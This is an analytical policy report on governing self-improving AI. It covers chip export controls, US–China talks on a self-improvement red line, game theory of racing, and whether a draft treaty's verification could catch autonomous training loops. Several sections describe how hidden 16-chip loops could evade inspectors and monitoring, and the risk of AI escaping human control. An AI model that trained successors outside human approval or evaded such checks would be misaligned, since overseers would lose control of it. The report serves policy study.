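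Classifying research as secret would be much harder. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a ban on publication, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction comparable to a bomb's. In 2026, models broke into real companies' systems during tests, which helps the government's case but still falls far short of that standard.

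Foreign publication would further weaken the legal case for restricting publication in the United States. If a team in Shanghai posts a method for self-improvement, a judge will ask what the country gains by forbidding an American to post it too. The export rules avoid this dispute for now by exempting research intended for publication.

### What controls can do to a loop abroad

BIS could try to forbid self-improvement by adding a condition to its H200 licences that bars buyers from letting AI systems train their successors autonomously. The condition would bind only companies that still wanted licensed chips, and someone would have to verify compliance inside Chinese data centres. It also conflicts with the rest of the policy, which aims to restrict chip sales to China, because BIS can attach conditions only to sales it licenses.

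Without such a condition, the controls raise prices and limit supply. In 2025, the *Financial Times* found that smuggled Blackwell servers sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. If rents rose by as much, the small loop that cost $14,000 would cost $21,000, which would stop almost nobody. A run of 10^26 operations is much harder to supply, because few smugglers can deliver 32,000 matching chips to one building at any price. Chip controls therefore slow frontier developers such as Moonshot far more than the team in Jakarta, and they don't disable any published copy of K3.

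Export controls on chips would also cause a shorter delay if self-improvement succeeded, because a loop that discovered better training methods would raise *g*. If *g* rose from 3 to 10, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be 12 months behind instead of 25. That assumes the loop could find those methods with few chips. A chip shortage would slow the search for better methods too if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues regard as unsettled.

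## The self-improvement red line in US–China diplomacy

Export controls can slow a laboratory in Hangzhou, but only the Chinese government can order it to stop. If Washington and Beijing both banned AI systems from autonomously training their successors, each government's ban would cover companies outside the other's jurisdiction. Chinese and Western scientists proposed wording for such a ban in 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed on any limit on self-improving AI.

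### How the wording changed

In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement with five red lines. One rules out AI systems that are able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people give "explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so the red line covers an AI system training its successor. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the statement, as did Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They signed as individuals, and the statement bound no government or company.

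The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 and left the choice of lines to them. One of the organisers' examples was a ban on AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

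The two wordings would treat some training loops differently. If AI writes the practice tasks, trains a successor and tests it, and an engineer approves the result, the 2025 wording permits the loop because a person authorised it, but the 2024 wording arguably does not, because it also requires human assistance.

Both wordings restrict what a system is *able* to do, which is a difficult test for an open-weight model to meet. Moonshot could require an engineer to approve each of its own training runs, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can write a loop that starts training runs without approval. Read strictly, either red line would forbid publishing any model capable of training its own successor.

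### Khanna's letters to the Chinese laboratories

Representative Ro Khanna, who has proposed a US ban on self-improving models, also asked the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American laboratories in committing to slow down until safeguards catch up. None responded by the September 22 deadline, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). The next day, a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding, enforceable and verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. The president would have to negotiate such an agreement, and a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

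Khanna then wrote to the three chief executives again. He asked whether they were developing, or intended to develop, AI that recursively improves itself, and what would keep people in control of it. He also asked about emergency shutdown, testing before release, and their timelines for superintelligence, and whether they would join technical working groups on verification and admit independent inspectors. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly.

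The letters gave the companies little reason to cooperate, since they also accused them of helping China's military and intelligence services and of copying American models. A company in Hangzhou could also hardly promise inspections to an American congressman without Beijing's permission. Khanna wrote that each refusal would "strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty". IANS reports that he also asked the US director of national intelligence to assess how well Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, and urged the intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor Chinese laboratories.

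### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Xi's three-day visit to Washington in late September, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue, due to meet by November, on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

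Such a channel works only if someone answers. Thorbecke (2026) recalls in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. An incident channel is also used after something has gone wrong, whereas a limit on self-improvement is meant to prevent the incident.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit in Shenzhen. China's official record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It records no response from Trump on AI, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

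The next day Trump sounded more favourable, saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong forum post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only detail, saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

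| Point | Trump's and Bessent's accounts | Xinhua's record |
|---|---|---|
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, without details | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed | Not mentioned |
| AI always under human control | Only for military use | Xi called for it, with no joint commitment recorded |
| Limit on self-improving AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong. The Chinese record is short, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a broader military commitment would be a natural next step. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the commitment would work. Even a detailed version would cover only the use of AI in war, so a laboratory in either country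 could repeatedly let AI systems train their own successors without breaking it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What China wants

Chinese officials accept that AI could escape human control, and they distrust foreigners who want to slow its development. Both views appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023. It called for AI to remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct other countries' AI development.

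Official warnings have since become stronger. In September 2026, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with an English edition. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Earlier versions of the framework were non-binding guidance.

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want and which might endanger humanity. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the starkest warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, and adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing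 down.

Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. US policy gives Beijing some grounds for this view. The Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

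The type of limit would affect this suspicion. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind. If both countries halved their pace, China would need 14 months to reach today's American level, and the United States would still be ahead then. If both countries instead agreed to stop at today's American level, Chinese laboratories could continue at full speed and catch up in seven months. China should therefore prefer a cap on capability, while the United States should prefer a limit on pace. A ban on autonomous training would most disadvantage the country whose models are best at AI research, which is probably the United States at present.

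Chinese companies also have their own reasons to continue. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks" that worry Americans. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), thinks that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to use American work on alignment and security. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

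Many Chinese researchers also expect slower progress. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they tend to imagine human-level AI emerging through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software. If Qian is right, a Chinese negotiator may not see why software self-improvement needs an emergency stop.

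### Whether one country can slow down first

Thompson sums up an argument often heard in the United States. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does too, and China won't.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that America cannot act alone. The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, defends this claim by arguing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that every month of lead also matters for safety because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. On this view, a country that slows down alone loses the time it would need to make AI safe.

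A lead only helps safety if the leader uses it to slow down or stop. A laboratory that is seven months ahead could stop for three months and resume four months ahead, even if its followers never slowed. With a four-month lead, it would resume only one month ahead after the same pause, which leaves little room for error in estimating the lead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This is convincing for audits and published safety plans, which take little of a large laboratory's time or compute, but much less so for a rule that halves the pace of American progress. Under such a rule, Chinese laboratories seven months behind would catch up in 14 months if their own pace did not change, and later if part of their progress depends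 on distilling American models.

Experts also disagree about how much catching up matters. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that the first to reach superintelligence could permanently subdue the other. He reports that nuclear security specialists also find this hard to believe.

American companies have the same problem with one another. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. An American law could give them that assurance because it would bind both companies, but no government has authority over both the United States and China.

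One country's restraint can also work as an opening offer. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But when the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests in 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, the Americans continued, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

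Washington could make a similar offer by limiting autonomous training for six months and renewing the limit only if China adopted one. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for Kennedy, because foreign instruments could detect an atmospheric explosion, whereas a training loop leaves far less evidence. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND recommends that the United States fund technology now to verify possible agreements, as part of a strategy of keeping its options open. That spending would be useful whether or not the United States limited training first.

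### When each side prefers to wait

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) tests whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two parties that each either start RSI or wait. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each RSI process does expected damage *r* to both parties. If both wait, both get 0.

Suppose first that the damage adds up. If B starts, A gets 1 − 2*r* by starting and −*r* by waiting. If B waits, A gets 1 − *r* by starting and 0 by waiting. Starting is better by 1 − *r* in either case, so the choice depends only on the risk:

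| Risk | Each party's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below ½ | Start | Both gain |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | Start | Both lose, and would have done better if both had waited |
| *r* above 1 | Wait | Neither loses anything |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = ¾, both parties start and each loses half a point.

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which RSI is either catastrophic or harmless no matter who does it, so a second process adds no danger. With *r* = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

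| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A waits** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to start, A should start too, since the danger exists anyway and A may as well have the benefit. If A expects B to wait, A should wait. Both starting and both waiting are therefore stable outcomes, but both starting is plainly worse. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other's candles could burn the house down anyway. They might fall into this out of habit if candles used to be small and harmless. Conitzer thinks the true risk probably lies between the two extremes.

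The same payoffs show how much trust A needs. If B will wait with probability *q*, then A gets −*r*(1 − *q*) on average by waiting, and 1 − *r* by starting, whatever B does. Waiting is better when

*q* > 1/*r*

The more dangerous A believes RSI to be, the less confident A has to be that B will wait. At *r* = 1.5, A has to be more than 67% sure, while at *r* = 10, just over 10% is enough.

This leaves out the fear of being the one without superintelligence. If a party that waits while the other starts suffers an extra loss *k*, the condition becomes *q* > (1 + *k*)/(*r* + *k*). With *r* = 1.5 and *k* = 1, A needs to be 80% certain that the other will wait. Much of the dispute over moving first is about the size of *k*. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that it is all over if America loses AI to China, which implies a very large *k*. With a large enough *k*, almost no assurance would persuade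 Washington to wait.

The two governments may also disagree about *r*. If Beijing estimated it at 0.25 and Washington at 1.5, Beijing would start in either version of the game. In the version where the danger doesn't add up, Washington would then start too, even though it would expect to lose. This is why the *Qiushi* article matters even though it doesn't call for a slowdown. If both sides come to believe *r* is well above 1, each needs only reasonable confidence that the other will wait. If they believe the damage adds up and *r* is between ½ and 1, each would gain by cheating, so an agreement would need penalties.

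### What two countries would leave out

A US–China agreement would cover the developers of most of the strongest models, but not Mistral in France, Sakana AI's new self-improvement laboratory in Tokyo or the team in Jakarta. It would also have to bind each country's companies abroad. Otherwise, the San Francisco laboratory could move its self-improvement loop to its Dublin subsidiary.

More parties make waiting harder to justify. If a single RSI process anywhere does the full damage, A should wait only if the chance that *everyone* else waits is above 1/*r*. At *r* = 1.5, one rival has to be 67% likely to wait. With ten rivals who decide independently, each has to be 96% likely to wait. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a team with 64 rented chips is much less likely than a frontier laboratory to build something catastrophic. But it suggests that an agreement should concentrate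 on the few places that could.

Washington and Beijing could also jointly press other countries. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the middle of their own arms race. Nearly every state eventually joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built the bomb. The United States has authority over most advanced AI chips, and China makes the main alternative. If both refused to supply data centres that ran forbidden self-improvement loops, a third country would struggle to train a frontier model.

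Neither government could withdraw the weights that people have already downloaded. They could agree to stop their companies from publishing stronger models, though China would give up more, because free models are part of what it offers developing countries. But a freeze at the leading laboratories in both countries would make the existing copies more important, because K3 would no longer fall further behind and any team elsewhere that kept improving it would narrow the gap.

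## Could a ban on autonomous training be verified? The test of a draft treaty

By early December 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed on no limit on self-improving AI, and neither would want one unless it could check that the other was complying. The most detailed public plan for such checks is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their 15 articles limit computing power and research, whether people or AI systems direct the work, and contain no separate ban on autonomous training. They chose these limits partly because computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities.

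### What the draft would forbid

The training limits are numbers of arithmetic operations:

- A new training run above 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty would be illegal above 10^23.
- Any run above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would allow only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

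These limits are low. The initial training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used an estimated 4.3 × 10^24 operations, more than four times the maximum. The Berkeley student's month of work on 64 rented chips used 6.6 × 10^22 operations, enough to require on-site inspectors.

Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes that 16 H100s hold, so anyone who wanted to load K3 entirely onto AI chips would need a registered cluster. V4.1-Flash, compressed in the same way, takes up less than 0.3 terabytes.

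The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that would improve AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. These restrictions would cover the search for better training methods in *ASI-Evolve*, whether a scientist or an agent carried it out.

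The draft has no article on open weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and accept that people will keep using those whose weights are published. The limit of 10^23 operations is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members. They could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the hardware itself, which goes well beyond the customer checks discussed earlier. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters. In principle, these rules would close the gap left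 by a deal between only the United States and China. If Indonesia refused to join, the team in Jakarta could keep its existing chips for a while but would struggle to replace them.

### What inspectors could find

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four claims that inspectors would have to establish:

1. Developers describe their declared work accurately.
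2. That work follows the rules.
3. Known clusters do no undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden cluster.

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors were worst at checking, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it judges what is ready as of mid-2025.

**Chip inventories.** To find hidden clusters, inspectors would compare sales records with the chips that owners declare, and track samples of new chips from the factory until they are destroyed. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Older chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, those chips would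 be enough for 62 clusters of 16. Governments could start an inventory with existing records, but a complete one would probably take years.

**Data-centre inspection.** Anyone who walks into a large data centre can see what it is, so the main difficulty is knowing which buildings to visit. The draft's appendix estimates how well each method works for clusters of different sizes:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registration due | Satellite images | Inspections |
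|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | Somewhat useful |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need for an illegal training run. They are too long for the lower limit on existing models, which a cluster of 100 chips could reach in 12 days. The treaty text also requires countries to register every cluster within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

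Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because uranium leaves particles that they can collect long after the work has stopped, whereas a chip carries no physical sign of what it once computed. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, has relied on governments' intelligence to learn of undeclared nuclear work, and AI inspectors would depend on such intelligence even more.

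They would also need permission to act on them. Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Other governments could treat a veto as a warning sign, but they would still not know what was at the site.

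The fullest evidence about a known cluster would come from its own chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Another chip feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Some AI chips already have versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic.

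Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. A country would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed. A hardware flaw could require replacing the chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier study, expect sufficiently secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

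**Analysis of what a cluster is running.** Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to existing chips, some to sample the data that the chips send one another and others to measure power use. They could also rerun random parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. These checks could show that a cluster had trained a model when its owner had declared that it was only answering users' questions.

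This equipment was not ready in mid-2025. Researchers had not solved some of the technical problems, and precise checks might need a device for each of several million chips. The measurements would also have margins of error. If inspectors could not account for 2% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would be missing the work of 2,000 chips, 125 times as many as the treaty lets anyone keep unregistered.

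Until better tools exist, the draft would put inspectors in the data centres. It would also permit slow connections between chips, which are fast enough for running a finished model but not for large-scale training. Owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

**Interviews and whistle-blowing** need no new technology and could reveal any kind of violation. A secret frontier project would involve many people who might talk. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. The draft treaty would protect employees who report violations and offer them and their families asylum.

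Nobody knows how well relying on staff to report violations would work against a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely. It will also work less well as AI takes over more of the research, although Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep some managers, overseers and maintenance workers. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the other country's cooperation. But an autonomous training loop on 16 chips might involve only one person, with no colleagues to report it.

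### What 16 hidden chips could do

Sixteen H100s are the most that the treaty would let anyone keep unregistered. At the speed used in the earlier examples, they could perform this many operations in a year:

16 chips × (4 × 10^14 operations per second) × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23

The draft assumes that each chip works about two and a half times as fast, using less precise arithmetic. The table gives both results.

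| Task | Operations | At the speed used here | At the draft's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the level that needs approval | 10^22 | 18 days | 7 days |
| Repeat the student's month on 64 chips | 6.6 × 10^22 | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| Reach the limit for existing models | 10^23 | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Reach the limit for new models | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Repeat the initial training of V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | 21 years | Almost 9 years |

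The cluster limit therefore works well against secret training from scratch, because a model comparable to V4.1-Flash would be badly out of date by the time 16 chips had finished training it.

A loop that starts with downloaded weights takes much less computation. Suppose V4.1-Flash writes 800 million tokens in each round, enough for eight attempts at each of ten thousand problems. Generating these tokens and training on them would take about 10^20 operations. Sixteen chips could perform these in four and a half hours and complete nearly 2,000 rounds in a year.

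The real number would be lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. Retraining every weight of V4.1-Flash by the usual method would also require the memory of about 110 H100s, so the operator would have to train a small set of added weights or use a smaller model. Even with a tenth as many rounds, the loop would run about every other day.

The loop would pass 10^22 operations after about 100 rounds and 10^23 after about 1,000. The draft's definition of a training run includes repeated self-play, which suggests that all the rounds would count together, but the draft has no explicit rule for adding up separate runs on the same weights. Such a rule would matter little if nobody knew about the loop, and its chips would draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. Lowering the limit to eight chips, which Scher and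 colleagues consider possible, would only double the times in the table and would make clusters harder to find.

The danger of such a loop is less clear. The loop could not test ideas on models anywhere near frontier size, but these chips could repeat the architecture and data experiments in *ASI-Evolve* in under four months. It is still unsettled whether experiments that small are enough to find better training methods. If they are, a hidden loop could make discoveries useful to someone with a large cluster. Either way, the treaty could prevent the secret training of a new frontier model far more reliably than the secret improvement of an existing one.

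### Whether people or AI directed the training

A ban on *autonomous* training is also hard to verify because chips and power use can reveal that a large run took place, but not who made the decisions. Even a perfect record of a run at a registered data centre, including the chips, operations, code, data and finished model, could be the same whether an engineer spent a week choosing the data or an agent chose it in a few seconds.

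On-chip records might help a little if the agent also ran on monitored chips. Its output could then include the command that started the training, which would be good evidence that AI launched the run. The command would not show whether a person had planned the experiment or would read the results before the next round.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that before calling self-improvement autonomous, one must specify how much people are involved, and where. The process may involve people, several AI agents and automatic tests, with no single program rewriting itself. A treaty would have to name the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a training run or choosing which model replaces the last.

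Researchers disagree about whether to draw such a line. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of their AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less to observe. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the results may not represent the field.

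More transparency would show how far automation had gone, but it would not settle whether a particular training run was autonomous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, which important decisions they leave to AI, and what agents have permission to do. Companies hold most of this information. Outsiders could use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and how computing power is divided, but those figures are only indirect evidence.

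Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on computing, a share of 75%. If it doubles its spending on computing, the share rises to 86%, even if people still make every decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together. They also suggest that companies report some of these measures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals could guide policy, but governments could not use them to identify a company that had broken a ban.

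*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that such measures do not specify how much automation is too much, and proposes a more direct test. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on it would stop until the team had fixed the problem.

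This would be a useful condition for approving large runs, because under the draft treaty inspectors would already be at the site. It would make it harder for people to approve work they did not understand. It would not prove that people had directed the work, since an engineer can learn to explain an experiment that an agent designed and ran. It also could not find a hidden loop, because it requires a laboratory that lets auditors in.

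The draft mostly avoids these difficulties by treating human and AI-run training alike. A run of 2 × 10^24 operations would be illegal even if people made every decision. A closed loop that used known methods and stayed below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

That approach worked better when existing models contributed less to research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring what existing models do is much harder than detecting the training of new ones. A year later, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. A treaty signed now would need limits on how laboratories use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

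### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues answer several objections, including that a ban on research is extreme and would be hard to enforce. They reply that the computing power needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. At that rate, a training run that would take 21 years today on the hidden cluster's 16 chips would take one year on the same chips less than three years from now.

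This is a strong argument that the treaty needs a research ban, but it does not show that anyone could enforce one. The draft relies on the small number of experts. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But the draft also says that smaller projects might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and AI agents could further reduce the number of people needed.

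Another objection is that tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This may convince someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not establish that governments need to look for clusters as small as 16 chips. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to much larger projects, partly because checking small ones could intrude on consumer hardware, and they regard the narrower scope as a possible safeguard against government overreach.

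The two groups also disagree about how long restrictions can last. Baker and colleagues think that nobody can prevent violations indefinitely as chips and methods improve, so verification should buy time to build defences against each new capability. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. If they are right, small hidden loops are a serious weakness in any treaty, but if defences can keep up, governments could tolerate some small violations and concentrate on large clusters. Negotiators made a similar choice in 1963, when they left underground tests out of the nuclear test ban because those were hard to detect.

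A country with many chips could also leave the treaty and act before others responded. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. The dispute procedure gives a suspected country five days to explain itself, and an inspection could take another day to begin, so six of those days might pass before inspectors entered the building. Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade, but would also end their ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on close monitoring and a credible threat of force.

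The threat of force makes mistakes dangerous. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Any force used in response must be proportionate, but evidence about a small cluster will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to temporary shutdowns or partial penalties. A treaty that covered small clusters would need these intermediate steps, because unexplained electricity use is weak grounds for an air strike.

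The paper containing the draft treaty acknowledges that governments are not ready to sign it. It suggests that the United States and China begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then exchange the locations of data centres and give notice of major training runs. These steps would not expose an autonomous training loop on 16 chips, but they would let both governments practise checking the large clusters they have a realistic chance of finding.
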